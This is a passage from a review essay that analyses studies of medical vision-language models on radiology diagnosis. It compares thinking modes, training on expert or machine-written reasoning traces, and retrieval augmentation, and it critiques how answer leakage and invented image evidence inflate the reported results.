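These gains look small compared with the effect of adding a radiologist's written summary of the images. Yao and colleagues tested this on 200 of the 720 cases, chosen at random, by adding text to the input alongside the images. In some runs the text came from Eurorad. In others the model wrote its own captions, summary or both before answering. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

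| Model | With the radiologist's summary | With the model's own text |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | +41.5 | −3.5 to −12.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | +50.5 | −3.0 to −6.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | +41.5 | −6.5 to −12.0 |
| GPT-5 | +42.0 | −7.0 to −9.5 |

Yao and colleagues report relative gains that imply an increase from about 32% to about 82% for GPT-5-nano, and from about 46% to about 88% for GPT-5. Even the weakest model could usually find the diagnosis once a radiologist had described the images in writing. Yao and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is extracting evidence from the images, and that the models' reasoning over text is largely adequate.

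However, the summaries may reveal too much to support that conclusion. Yao and colleagues checked only the patient's history for leaked diagnoses, not the summaries. In one of their examples, a man has an injury where the kidney drains into the ureter, the tube to the bladder. The summary describes urine leaking from a breach at that junction and mentions treatment with a stent, and the correct option is a laceration of the junction. In another example, a woman has discharge from the nipple. Their account of her history and imaging ends with a laboratory test that confirmed abscesses on both sides, and the correct option is "subareolar abscesses". If the summary that the models received included that test result, they only had to find the matching option.

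As with the findings in Gu and colleagues' test, the radiologists knew the diagnosis when they wrote, so the 40 to 50 points overstate what better image reading alone would bring. Their captions for individual images, which summarize the case less, must have added at least 26 points on their own, since the summary beat them by 8 to 15. Captions can also leak the diagnosis, but only a lot of leakage would reduce these effects to the five to seven points that thinking usually added.

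The losses from the models' own text don't have this problem, because the models had no access to the diagnosis. With 200 cases, a drop of three points is only six answers, so any one of the smaller losses could be chance. But all four models got worse in every version of the test. Yao and colleagues think that the models' descriptions often miss the side, the exact location or the key pattern, and that the models rely too much on their own text. They cite the low overlap in wording with the radiologists' descriptions (about 0.13 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1), but this is weak evidence, since two accurate descriptions can share few words.

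### Errors in individual steps

Yao and colleagues also looked for the errors directly by splitting models' explanations into single statements. Two medical experts checked 202 statements from 50 cases and found errors in 44 of the statements. Of these, 34 (77.27%) involved misreading an image and 10 (22.73%) involved faulty reasoning. The experts agreed well on which statements were false (kappa = 0.82).

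To get a larger sample, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5 grade its own explanations of all 720 cases, checking them against the radiologists' notes. It marked 1,509 of 6,425 statements as false, about the same rate as the experts found. Image reading was again the most common problem, at 64% of the false statements, but GPT-5 also attributed 39% to reasoning and 24% to medical knowledge, since one statement can have several kinds of error. Even when the final answer was right, 15% of the statements were false. Among the statements that GPT-5 rated as critical to a right answer, only 4% were false.

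The case of the woman with abscesses shows how the errors connect. GPT-5 described a solid nodule inside a milk duct on the ultrasound and a small lesion with no inflammation around it on the MRI. The real images showed fluid-filled cavities in both breasts, with inflamed tissue around them. GPT-5 then diagnosed papillomas, which are benign growths in the ducts. The expert classed this as a reasoning error, but it follows fairly naturally from the two misreadings, so the count may understate the share of errors that begin with an image. Some labels are also harsh on GPT-5. For example, the expert faulted it for relying on discharge from one breast, which the original history recorded before the patient corrected it.

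A false statement in a model's explanation didn't necessarily cause its wrong answer. In one case, a parasite had caused cysts in a young man's brain, lungs and liver. GPT-5 chose a brain abscess and wrote that the imaging findings, "although not described, would likely show" one. It seems to have reasoned from the symptoms alone, a failure that a count of misread images doesn't really capture.

### Thinking about simpler images

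Most medical image questions are simpler than these cases, and thinking helps less with them. In *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) switched thinking on and off in Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL. Several of the researchers work at ByteDance. The models answered 1,192 yes/no questions and 1,053 open questions from VQA-RAD. They also wrote captions for 2,000 other radiology images, and the researchers counted how many of the relevant medical concepts the models identified.

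Thinking made little difference on the VQA-RAD questions, and Gemini's accuracy on the open-ended ones fell by a relative 1.28%. The gains were slightly clearer on the concept and caption tasks, which Hong and colleagues attribute to those tasks' greater complexity. But Seed1.5-VL used few thinking tokens on them, so its gain is hard to explain by long thinking.

The prompts asked for the same short answers in both modes, so differences in how the models worded their answers can explain little of the result. Under these conditions, longer thinking had almost no effect on VQA-RAD scores, whereas step-by-step prompts lowered scores on the same dataset for all seven models that Wu and colleagues tested. The comparison is loose because the models are different.

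Thinking also made the answers less consistent. Hong and colleagues asked each yes/no question three times, with some randomness in how the model chose its tokens. With thinking on, the share of questions with three identical answers fell by 8.8% for Gemini and by 0.84% for Seed1.5-VL. Each token in a reasoning trace is another chance for two runs to diverge.

Newer models have the same difficulty with ordinary pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Visual perception questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less on them than on text and symbolic tasks. Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model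 had failed, so these results apply to known weak spots rather than to pictures in general.

Looking at an image more often doesn't reliably help either. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives models 161 questions about scientific images and tools for inspecting the images and running code. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in November 2026, with 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT.

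### Why thinking can help when step-by-step prompts hurt

The gains on MedThinkVQA conflict less than they seem to with the losses that Wu and colleagues measured, because the two experiments roughly agree where they tested similar models. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 3.3 points in Wu and colleagues' experiment with a step-by-step prompt, and 2.1 points on MedThinkVQA with thinking on. The clear gains came from GPT-5.2, its smaller relatives and the larger Qwen3.5 models, none of which Wu and colleagues tested.

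Training probably explains part of the difference. Developers teach models to think through large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards reasoning traces that end in a correct answer. A model trained this way can learn to try out a diagnosis, check it and drop it if the check fails. A model that is only prompted to explain its steps has had less training in this and is more likely to continue from whatever it wrote first.

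GPT-5 gained up to 8.1 points from thinking but lost at least 7 on the same benchmark when it wrote captions or a summary before answering. One possible explanation, which Yao and colleagues did not test, is that writing a summary forces the model to select findings from eight images before it has considered any diagnosis. The summary then stays in its input as if it were evidence. When the model thinks freely, it can consider an abscess first and then check whether the lesion contains fluid.

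The questions also differ in how much reasoning can help. Suppose that writing out its reasoning makes a model commit to a misreading in 10 out of 100 cases, all of which it would otherwise have got right. If the question is whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax, reasoning can add little, and accuracy falls by about 10 points. If the question is which of five diseases fits a history and eight images, weighing the options might correct 15 other cases, and accuracy would rise by five points. The model reads images equally badly in both examples. This explanation fits the finding that thinking helped GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B even without images, and Kelly and colleagues' contrast between text and pictures.

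Filtering out the 1,254 cases that text-only models could answer probably enlarged the gain from thinking. A leading model would probably get most of those cases right with or without thinking, so the average gain over an unfiltered set of Eurorad cases would be smaller than the five to seven points that Yao and colleagues found.

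## Training models on written diagnostic reasoning

Prompts and thinking settings leave the model itself unchanged. Developers can also train a model on diagnostic reasoning, so that it learns which features of a scan to describe and how they lead to a diagnosis. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example reasoning traces, while reinforcement learning has it write its own traces and rewards it when the answer is right.

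### How the two methods work

Each example for supervised fine-tuning consists of an image, a question, a trace and an answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the example text more probable, by minimising

−[log P(c₁ | X, Z) + log P(c₂ | X, Z, c₁) + … + log P(A | X, Z, c₁, …, cₙ)].

As before, c₁ to cₙ are the trace and A is the answer. Training on answers alone keeps only log P(A | X, Z). Most terms in the longer sum belong to the trace, so a model can reduce the total substantially by learning the phrasing of radiology reports. The model also predicts each token during training given the example's earlier text, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

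Reinforcement learning needs only questions with known answers. In the usual variant, GRPO, the model writes several traces for the same question, and training makes the traces that score above the group's average more likely. If every trace is wrong, none beats the average and the model learns nothing about the answer. If each trace has a 20% chance of being right, a group of eight has an 83% chance of including at least one right answer. If each has a 1% chance, the group's chance falls to 8%.

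### Expert traces for brain scans

Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *S-Chain*, compared training on answers, on machine-written reasoning traces and on traces written by doctors. Three doctors annotated about 12,000 brain MRI slices from a public Alzheimer's collection. They drew boxes around regions the disease affects, described any shrinkage and graded it on standard scales. The possible diagnoses are no dementia, mild dementia and moderate dementia. A trace gives the coordinates of the boxes, then the description and then the grade. The dataset took about 2,100 hours of expert work, including 1,500 hours translating it into 15 more languages, though the main experiments used the English version.

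The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of five models with four to eight billion parameters each. Two of the columns show results when the models also received retrieved medical text.

| Model | Answers alone | Answers + retrieval | Expert traces | Expert traces + retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExGra-Med | 49.4 | 50.3 | 60.4 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-Med | 46.8 | 50.8 | 55.7 | 59.5 |
| MedGemma | 45.9 | 47.6 | 59.4 | 56.7 |
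| Qwen2.5-VL | 50.5 | 54.3 | 55.0 | 60.8 |
| InternVL2.5 | 50.5 | 52.3 | 53.4 | 58.3 |

Expert traces helped all five models. The three medical models gained between 8.9 and 13.5 points, and the two general ones gained 4.5 and 2.9. Qwen2.5-VL's gain is hard to interpret because it went through the training data six times with traces and three times without, at a learning rate five times higher.

GPT-4.1 wrote the boxes and explanations for the machine-written version from the image, the question and the correct answer. The medical models scored four or five points higher when trained on the doctors' traces than on GPT-4.1's. Training on GPT-4.1's traces must therefore have raised scores by roughly four to nine points over training on answers alone. This is surprising, because the models apparently became more accurate by learning from traces that mostly pointed to the wrong place. After training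 on GPT-4.1's traces, ExGra-Med drew boxes that overlapped the doctors' by only 4.3% (the shared area as a percentage of the combined area), compared with 25.3% after training on the doctors' traces.

Le-Duc and colleagues also altered the boxes in ExGra-Med's training data. With boxes taken from other images, its accuracy fell from 60.4% to 55.4%. With no boxes, it fell to 44.4%, which is worse than training on answers alone. They conclude that accurate boxes matter a lot, but it is hard to see why boxes from another person's brain image should raise accuracy by 11 points over having no boxes.

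Some of this may be noise, because the 1,542 test images come from only nine patients. The average patient supplies 11% of the images, so a change in a model's diagnosis of one patient can raise or lower its score by as much as ExGra-Med gained from the traces. The five models' results also aren't independent confirmations, because all five were tested on the same nine patients.

### What retrieval added to S-Chain

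The retrieved text came from MIRIAD, a collection of medical questions and answers based on peer-reviewed papers. Le-Duc and colleagues searched it with keywords such as disease names and imaging terms, and attached the top five passages to every question in the task. The passages could explain what dementia looks like on MRI, but they were apparently the same for questions about healthy and ill patients.

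Without traces, retrieval added between 0.9 and 4.0 points. When added to expert traces, it raised scores by 3.8 to 5.8 points in four models and lowered MedGemma's score by 2.7. Le-Duc and colleagues call the traces the dominant source of improvement, which is true of the medical models. In the two general models, however, retrieval alone came within about a point of expert traces alone, without requiring doctors' annotations. A search that used the patient's own findings would have been a stronger test of retrieval.

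### More reasoning or more labels?

An expert trace contains information that the diagnosis alone lacks, such as where the brain has shrunk and how badly. A model might benefit from training on that information even if it writes nothing before it answers. Researchers could test this by training one model to grade the shrinkage in separate questions and give the diagnosis directly, then comparing it with a model trained on full traces. S-Chain's experiments don't include this comparison.

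Fan, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Step-CoT*, tested something close to the first half of that comparison. They had the language model DeepSeek-R1 read radiologists' reports on 10,068 chest X-rays and answer seven questions about each, starting with whether there was an abnormal density and ending with the diagnosis, and a physician checked the labels. They then trained six existing image models with and without the intermediate steps. Including the steps raised diagnostic accuracy by 3.8 to 9.3 points. The models chose a label for each step and wrote no text, so extra labels can evidently help a good deal without written reasoning.

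The absolute scores are less impressive. Of the 1,518 test images, 1,019 are normal, so a program that always answered "normal" would score 67%. Four of the six models scored lower than that without the steps, and the best reached only 73.1% with them. A second test on 985 X-rays from another collection is more convincing, because each X-ray shows one of eight diseases and always answering "normal" would score zero. The gains on that test were 5.2 to 7.3 points, from starting scores of 26% to 34%.

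Fan and colleagues also built a model with a memory that carries information from one step to the next. Removing the memory cut the model's accuracy on the diagnosis from 78.3% to 65.5%. It also cut accuracy on the first question from 91.8% to 73.7%, even though that question has no earlier answers to build on, so removing the memory must have damaged the model in some way besides depriving it of earlier answers. The drop in diagnostic accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that the later steps build on the earlier ones.

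Using a third dataset, Zhou, Sheng and Shen (2026), in *Med-Agentic*, trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B on the same 29,992 images. The version that learned only disease labels scored 60.1% on familiar kinds of images and 35.8% on unfamiliar ones. Another version, which first learned to describe single features, such as colour or margin, and then learned full traces built from those descriptions, scored 64.6% and 44.5%. Extra images can't explain the difference, but the extra information in the feature descriptions could, as could the doctors' grades in S-Chain.

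*OpenMedReason* (Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) used many more examples, about 450,000. About 196,000 of these pair figures from published biomedical articles with reasoning traces based on the caption and the surrounding text. The rest come from existing datasets, for which GPT-5-mini wrote the traces. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in per cent. The four familiar sets are SLAKE, VQA-RAD, PathVQA and PMC-VQA, and the two unfamiliar ones are harder collections of clinical questions.

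| Training | Four familiar sets | Two unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 29.0 |
| Traces for existing datasets | 66.4 | 29.8 |
| The same, plus article-based examples | 67.4 | 32.3 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 69.2 | 32.5 |

Baghbanzadeh and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, so longer training doesn't explain the gain from the article-based examples. However, those examples added new images and questions as well as traces, and the researchers didn't train a version of the model on the same questions with only the answers. The 3.3 points that fine-tuning added on the unfamiliar sets are therefore the combined effect of the new images, questions and traces.

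Some test questions may have ended up in the training data, which is another reason to doubt the scores on familiar sets. The training data include 3,548 examples from VQA-RAD and 33,536 from PathVQA, but these sets contain only 3,515 and 32,799 questions. Duplicates could also explain the excess. Adding the article-based examples raised accuracy from 48.2% to 77.4% on a benchmark that Baghbanzadeh and colleagues built in the same way as those examples. Accuracy rose by only one point on the familiar sets and 2.5 points on the unfamiliar ones, so much of the larger gain probably reflects the style of the questions.

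### Sharpening what the model can already do

Reinforcement learning added little to OpenMedReason's accuracy on unfamiliar questions. One explanation, which Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) give in *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at things it could already do some of the time. They compared three related models on MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images with 12 classification tasks: the general Qwen2.5-VL-7B; OctoMed, which had extensive medical fine-tuning; and QoQ-Med, which had medical reinforcement learning.

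To check how much the vision encoders captured, Jeddi and colleagues froze each one and trained a simple classifier on its output, a method called linear probing. On blood cells, the classifier reached 96.2% with the general model's encoder. When the whole model was given the same task as a multiple-choice question, it scored 13.2%, about what guessing among eight cell types would yield. OctoMed scored 76.0%, although its encoder did no better on the probe. The general model's encoder had already captured the differences between the cells, and fine-tuning taught the language model to use them. Some errors that look like failures of vision may therefore arise after the encoder. On other tasks, such as classifying kidney tissue, the probe reached only about 50%, so better use of the encoder's output could not have helped as much.

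OctoMed beat the general model on all 12 tasks, while QoQ-Med beat it on five and lost on seven. The models also differ in their training data, so this comparison is a poor test of the two methods. Jeddi and colleagues therefore ran reinforcement learning themselves on three of the tasks, starting once from the general model and once from OctoMed. Accuracy rose on the task they trained on and often on closely related tasks, such as those showing the same organs from another angle, but it hardly changed on a different type of image.

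The researchers measured Pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct, to distinguish new abilities from greater consistency. The gains in accuracy depended on the initial Pass@16, and reinforcement learning sometimes lowered Pass@16, especially in the general model. Fine-tuning seems to have widened the range of questions the model could get right, since OctoMed had both the higher Pass@16 and the higher accuracy.

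Pass@16 is a weak measure for multiple-choice questions, though. Sixteen random guesses will include the right answer at least once 88% of the time when there are eight options, and 99% of the time when there are four. A high score needn't mean that the model has hidden ability, and a lower score after training may only mean that it guesses less randomly. The lack of transfer to other types of image is better evidence for Jeddi and colleagues' view.

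They then followed their own advice by training OctoMed, which had already been fine-tuned, with reinforcement learning on 8,000 questions from PMC-VQA. Its average score across six benchmarks rose by about 2.7 points. The Med-Agentic results fit the theory less well. Plain reinforcement learning after fine-tuning added only 1.2 points on familiar kinds of images but 5.8 on unfamiliar ones. That model had already learned from 30 datasets, which may have given it enough to build on, and the unfamiliar set has only 519 images. These training runs were all small, so they are a poor guide to the large-scale reinforcement learning behind the thinking modes of leading models.

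### Traces written with the answer in hand

Most developers can't afford thousands of hours of doctors' time, so they have AI models write the reasoning traces. These models often get the diagnosis wrong on their own, and the simplest remedy is to give them the correct diagnosis and ask for the reasoning.

Baghbanzadeh and colleagues did this in two stages. OctoMed received the image, the question, the correct answer and the article's text about the figure, and drafted an explanation. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the draft so that it moved from the visible findings to their interpretation and then to the answer. The researchers instructed it not to say that it had been given the answer, not to mention the caption or the article, and to avoid hedging where possible. One resulting explanation, about a patient who had had an abdominal tumour removed, reads as if its writer had started from the scan.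 It begins "First, I examine", describes a gap in the body's largest vein, considers an abscess and other complications, and concludes that the surgeons cut or tied the vein.

The writer of a trace has the caption, but the model in training has only the image. If 30% of the training traces for questions like the earlier X-ray example mention a thin white line, but the line is too faint for the encoder to capture, the model can't learn which images have it. It minimises its training loss by giving the sentence about the line a 30% probability regardless of the image. In use, it will then describe a line in about 30% of such X-rays and diagnose a pneumothorax. The trace will be fluent and will support the diagnosis, but neither will have any basis in the image. For OpenMedReason, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues kept the encoder frozen throughout training, so it could not improve.

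Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this if the reward ignores the content of the reasoning trace. Their reward gave up to two points for the right format and two for the right answer, so the model lost no points for an invented line as long as its answer was correct.

The paper's own evaluation compared each trace with a checklist of observations that a good explanation should include. Training raised the share of image observations that the model mentioned from 45% to 74%, and the share of those mentions that were correct from 76% to 88%. GPT-5-mini's traces included fewer of the observations (68%), but 91% of those were correct. Training thus improved the model's accuracy, but had a larger effect on what it mentioned. GPT-5-mini also compared whole traces and rated the trained model's above the original model's 86% of the time. Since GPT-5-mini had edited the training traces, written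 the checklists and done the grading, it may simply favour traces that resemble its own.

A model that has the correct diagnosis can still invent evidence. In one of S-Chain's brain scans, doctors found only a widened fissure and no shrinkage. GPT-4.1, which had the correct diagnosis, described a lesion in the left frontal region compressing the brain.

Still, giving the writer the diagnosis makes the traces more useful for training. In Med-Agentic, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote some of the traces from the datasets' labels, and a program assembled others from existing annotations and the confirmed diagnosis. When Zhou, Sheng and Shen withheld the diagnosis, the trained model's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 67.2% on familiar kinds of images and from 56.5% to 52.9% on unfamiliar ones. This is a fairly small loss if it makes the traces more honest. But the experiment measured only accuracy, and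 a writer without the diagnosis may invent evidence for a wrong one.

OpenMedReason relies mainly on its source articles to keep its reasoning traces accurate. Baghbanzadeh and colleagues kept a figure only if the article explained the evidence for the answer. In a final check, another AI model rejected traces with claims that neither the image nor the article supported. A physician reviewed 100 examples from their benchmark and found the reasoning consistent with the source in all of them. The traces are therefore probably mostly true of the images, but a model trained on them may still be unable to detect what they describe.

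Le-Duc and colleagues worked on that second problem. Giving ExGra-Med the doctors' boxes as coordinates hardly improved its accuracy, which was 62%. Drawing the boxes on the image raised accuracy to 73% and made its descriptions match the marked regions more consistently. Supplying the doctors' written descriptions along with the coordinates raised accuracy to 99%, though the wording may have revealed the diagnosis if the doctors knew it when they wrote. None of this is available for a new patient whose scan no doctor has marked, so they also added a term to the training loss that pulls the model's internal representation of the trace towards the visual tokens inside the boxes and away from the rest. Accuracy rose from 60.4% to 62.5%, which could easily be chance with nine test patients.

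## Reasoning and literature search compared on the same radiology cases

Gu and colleagues provide the closest available comparison of reasoning and retrieval on the same medical images. They ran searches for each of their 500 Eurorad cases, and some of the models they tested come both with and without a thinking mode. S-Chain did not test searches about individual patients.

Each model diagnosed the cases under four conditions:

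- With no added evidence, it received only the patient's history and images.
- With cited papers, it also received the abstracts of papers that the case's own authors had cited, about 6.5 per case.
- With standard RAG, two embedding models searched 39.65 million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical research. Each returned its five best matches, and software merged and reranked them.
- With agent search, an agent called MiroFlow searched the live web in several rounds.

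Eurorad published all the cases in 2025. According to Gu and colleagues, that was after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them.

### Thinking compared with searching

Alibaba's Qwen3-VL comes in an instruct version, which answers without lengthy reasoning, and a thinking version. The table gives Hit@1 in per cent for cases where the model had to name the disease without a list of options.

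| Size | Instruct | Thinking | Instruct + standard RAG | Instruct + agent search | Instruct + cited papers | Thinking + cited papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235B-A22B | 13.0 | 13.2 | 10.2 | 16.7 | 69.8 | 67.6 |
| 32B | 11.2 | 12.6 | 9.2 | 17.4 | 70.2 | 65.0 |
| 30B-A3B | 7.6 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 18.0 | 66.4 | 58.0 |
| 8B | 5.0 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 15.8 | 67.6 | 56.0 |
| Average | 9.20 | 11.00 | 8.65 | 16.98 | 68.50 | 61.65 |

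The average changes from the plain instruct version are:

- thinking: (0.2 + 1.4 + 2.8 + 2.8) / 4 = +1.8 points
- standard RAG: (−2.8 − 2.0 + 0.8 + 1.8) / 4 = −0.55, or about −0.6
- agent search: (3.7 + 6.2 + 10.4 + 10.8) / 4 = +7.8
- cited papers: (56.8 + 59.0 + 58.8 + 62.6) / 4 = +59.3

Agent search raised accuracy about four times as much as thinking did, and an ordinary search of PubMed added nothing. The gain from thinking was only nine more correct diagnoses in 500, although all four model sizes improved. Alibaba also trained the two versions separately, so some of the difference may come from the training rather than the written reasoning. Agent search itself involves reasoning, because the agent has to decide what to look up and interpret the results. Its 7.8-point gain is the combined effect of that reasoning and the pages it found.

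With agent search, the thinking versions of the models averaged 17.9%, less than a point above the instruct versions. With the cited papers, they scored lower than the instruct versions at every size, by 2.2, 5.2, 8.4 and 11.6 points, or 6.9 on average. One possible reason is that when the input already contains the right diagnosis, the best strategy is to repeat it, and a long reasoning trace gives the model more chances to switch to another. The smaller models, which lost the most, may also have had trouble keeping track of several abstracts, eight images and their own reasoning.

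### Papers that contain the diagnosis

The 59 points don't measure what better searching could achieve, because doctors who write up a case choose the references after they know the diagnosis, and many of those references will be about that disease. In the earlier case of nail–patella syndrome, the doctors could have cited something like *Nail-Patella Syndrome*, an entry in GeneReviews, a reference work on inherited disorders. Its abstract begins with the name of the disease and lists the kinds of signs the patient had. A model that receives half a dozen such abstracts only has to repeat the name they have in common.

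The scores fit this explanation. Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, rose from 8.8% to 79.2% when given the cited papers, overtaking GPT-5.2, which reached 73.4%. Qwen3-VL-8B came within about two points of a version almost thirty times its size. If the papers had mainly supplied knowledge for the models to reason with, the stronger models should have made better use of it.

The multiple-choice results are harder to explain. With the cited papers, Gemma-3-12B chose correctly in 65.2% of cases, exactly its score without them, even though choosing from four or five options should be easier than naming the disease unprompted. Gu and colleagues suggest that the options already activate a model's stored knowledge, which leaves the papers little to add. But the model's multiple-choice score rose to 77.6% when it received the radiologist's findings instead of the images, so it had room to improve.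 The language model that graded the free-text answers may have been too lenient, or the models may have made too little use of the abstracts when given options. Either way, the exact size of the 59-point gain is doubtful.

Gu and colleagues conclude that retrieval, rather than reasoning, is the main bottleneck in using these models. The experiment with cited papers is weak support for this, because finding those papers usually requires already suspecting the disease. That suspicion often has to come from the images, so a model may fail to find the papers because it misread the scan.

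### Why small models scored alike with agent search

The 13 models other than GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview and Kimi-K2.5 (a large open model from Moonshot) scored between 5.0% and 15.8% without added evidence, and between 15.8% and 19.6% with agent search. With agent search, the 4B and 12B versions of Gemma-3 had the same Hit@1 (16.4%) and Hit@3 (29.7%).

This could be because one fixed model inside MiroFlow examines the case, runs the searches and writes up the results before the tested model answers. Every small model would then receive much the same text and draw much the same diagnosis from it. This is a guess, because Gu and colleagues do not say which model ran the searches. If it is right, the weakest models gained most because they relied on a stronger model's judgment, and the table overstates what searching would add to a model working by itself.

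The leading models generally gained less. GPT-5.2's Hit@1 rose by 0.1 points and Gemini's by 2.7. Kimi is an exception, with a gain of 8.7 points, which a fixed write-up of the same quality for every model would not easily explain. GPT-5.2's Hit@3 rose from 35.0% to 41.1%, so the search put the right diagnosis in its top three more often, but hardly more often in first place.

Agent search may have had another advantage. Eurorad publishes its cases online with their diagnoses, and MiroFlow searched the web without constraints, so it could have found the case it was working on. It can't have done so often, or most models would have scored well above 20%. The number of cases may also differ between conditions. A score out of 500 has to be a multiple of 0.2%. All the scores in the other three conditions are, but many agent scores, such as 16.7%, are not, perhaps because some searches failed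 and were left out of the count.

### When search finds the wrong papers

Standard RAG lowered scores most in the stronger models. GPT-5.2 fell from 25.4% to 15.4% and Gemini from 34.2% to 28.4%, while four of the weakest models improved slightly.

To find out what went wrong, Gu and colleagues sorted each diagnosis by whether it was correct and whether the supplied text supported it. The table shows percentages averaged across all 16 models.

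| Outcome | Cited papers | Standard RAG | Agent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, supported by the text | 64.5 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| Correct, from the model's own knowledge | 2.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Wrong, but supported by the text | 21.7 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Wrong and unsupported | 11.7 | 31.6 | 26.8 |

With standard RAG, 57.3% of diagnoses were wrong but agreed with the retrieved papers. Gu and colleagues call these "evidence-misled" and argue that the models follow whatever text they receive too closely. They are probably partly right, since the models rarely overrode bad abstracts with their own knowledge. But the label exaggerates the harm. Without retrieval, the 16 models were right in only 13.5% of cases on average, so the papers can't have turned a right answer into a wrong one more often than that, and the net loss in accuracy was about two points. In most of the 57.3%, the model would have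 been wrong anyway, and retrieval added a published paper that supported the error. A doctor might find such an answer more persuasive than an unsupported one, a danger that accuracy scores don't measure.

The search failed because Gu and colleagues used the patient's history as the query. For the man with nail–patella syndrome, most papers that resemble his history will be about liver disease in people with HIV. The signs in his bones are in the images, which the two embedding models can't process. Gu and colleagues measured the overlap in wording between the histories and the cited papers at 0.06 to 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare words more weight.

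Earlier research on questions without images had also found that the benefit of retrieval depended on whether the search could reach the right paper. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested six language models on 7,663 questions. The models reasoned step by step both with and without first receiving 32 retrieved passages, so the comparison shows what retrieval adds to reasoning. With retrieval, GPT-4's average accuracy rose from 73.4% to 80.0%. Its accuracy fell by between one and three points on each of three sets of exam questions, but rose by 8 and 31 points on two sets of questions about published research.

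Nearly all of the rise in the average came from the 31-point gain on PubMedQA, a set whose questions originally come with a passage from the relevant paper. Xiong and colleagues removed those passages, but the search covered PubMed and could often find closely related text. Exam questions have no corresponding paper to find. The choice of collection also mattered, and searching the wrong one could lower accuracy. On the yes/no research questions, the older GPT-3.5 scored 74.3% without retrieval, 88.5% when a keyword search covered PubMed, and 60.4% when the same search covered StatPearls, a collection of clinical reference articles.

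*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual steps of the method. Eighteen medical experts checked answers to 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A retrieved passage counted as relevant if it supported at least one of the statements a good answer had to include. Of the top 16 passages, 22% were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. Results were worse for the exam-style questions, which Kim, Sohn and colleagues attributed to their dense clinical detail.

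The models then selected poorly from the retrieved passages. GPT-4o cited an average of 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per question. With retrieval, the share of answers without factual errors fell by six percentage points from 68% for GPT-4o, and by one point from 39.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. The experts agreed only moderately on what was factual, though each expert compared all the models' answers to the same question. Irrelevant citations did less harm than these figures suggest. When GPT-4o cited an irrelevant passage, 95.2% of its statements were true, compared with 97.1% when it cited a relevant one.

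Accuracy improved when a filter trained on the experts' judgments removed irrelevant passages and the model used its own draft answer as the search query. Neither change was reliable alone, but together they raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 points, from 52.8% to 64.8% on one set of exam questions. Most of that gain came from using more passages, since ordinary retrieval with 32 passages reached 62.0%. On a harder set, the two changes raised Llama's accuracy from 13.6% to 21.8%, compared with 18.0% for ordinary retrieval. GPT-4o gained 6.6 points on the harder set and nothing on three sets where it already scored above 86%.

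### Starting from a radiologist's findings

Drafting an answer before searching works because the draft's language is closer to that of medical papers than the patient's history is. For a scan, the closest equivalent would be a good description of the image. Such a description helped GPT-5.2 a great deal even without a search, and Gu and colleagues found the same pattern in the other models. Averaged over the four Qwen3-VL instruct versions, Hit@1 was 6.9% with the history alone, 9.2% with the history and images, and 42.4% with the history and the radiologist's findings. All 16 models gained at least 26 points from the findings. The 8B model scored higher with findings (39.8%) than Gemini did with images (34.2%).

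Giving the models a radiologist's findings did not make thinking more useful. With the history and findings, the thinking versions averaged 37.9%, 4.5 points less than the instruct versions. This counts against the idea that misread images are the main reason written reasoning fails, because here a radiologist had already read the images. The cause may be these particular thinking versions, which also did worse with the cited papers. At least in this family of models, a good description of the images helped far more than extra reasoning about it.

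Using the findings as a search query would have shown how much a literature search can add once someone has read the scan properly, but Gu and colleagues did not do this. Kim, Li and colleagues (2025) did something close to it in *Learning to Reason About Rare Diseases Through Retrieval-Augmented Agents*. They tested a system called RADAR on NOVA, a collection of about 900 brain MRI scans covering 281 rare conditions. RADAR works from the patient's history and an expert's written caption, and doesn't process the scans themselves.

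A first agent lists ten candidate diagnoses. A second agent writes questions that might help to tell them apart, picks a keyword from each question and looks it up in Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference with articles and cases. It answers each question using the five best-matching passages. A third agent reads everything and gives one main diagnosis and four alternatives. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the main diagnosis was correct. In the collaborative set-up, three agents discussed the case until they agreed, and in the challenger set-up, one agent gave the others adversarial information. Neither set-up allowed the agents to look anything up.

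| Model | One agent | Collaborative | Challenger | RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.9 | 48.6 | 47.7 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.6 | 45.6 | 41.5 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.5 | 38.4 | 37.9 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.2 | 36.9 | 35.1 | 43.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 31.0 | 33.6 | 36.1 | 38.2 |

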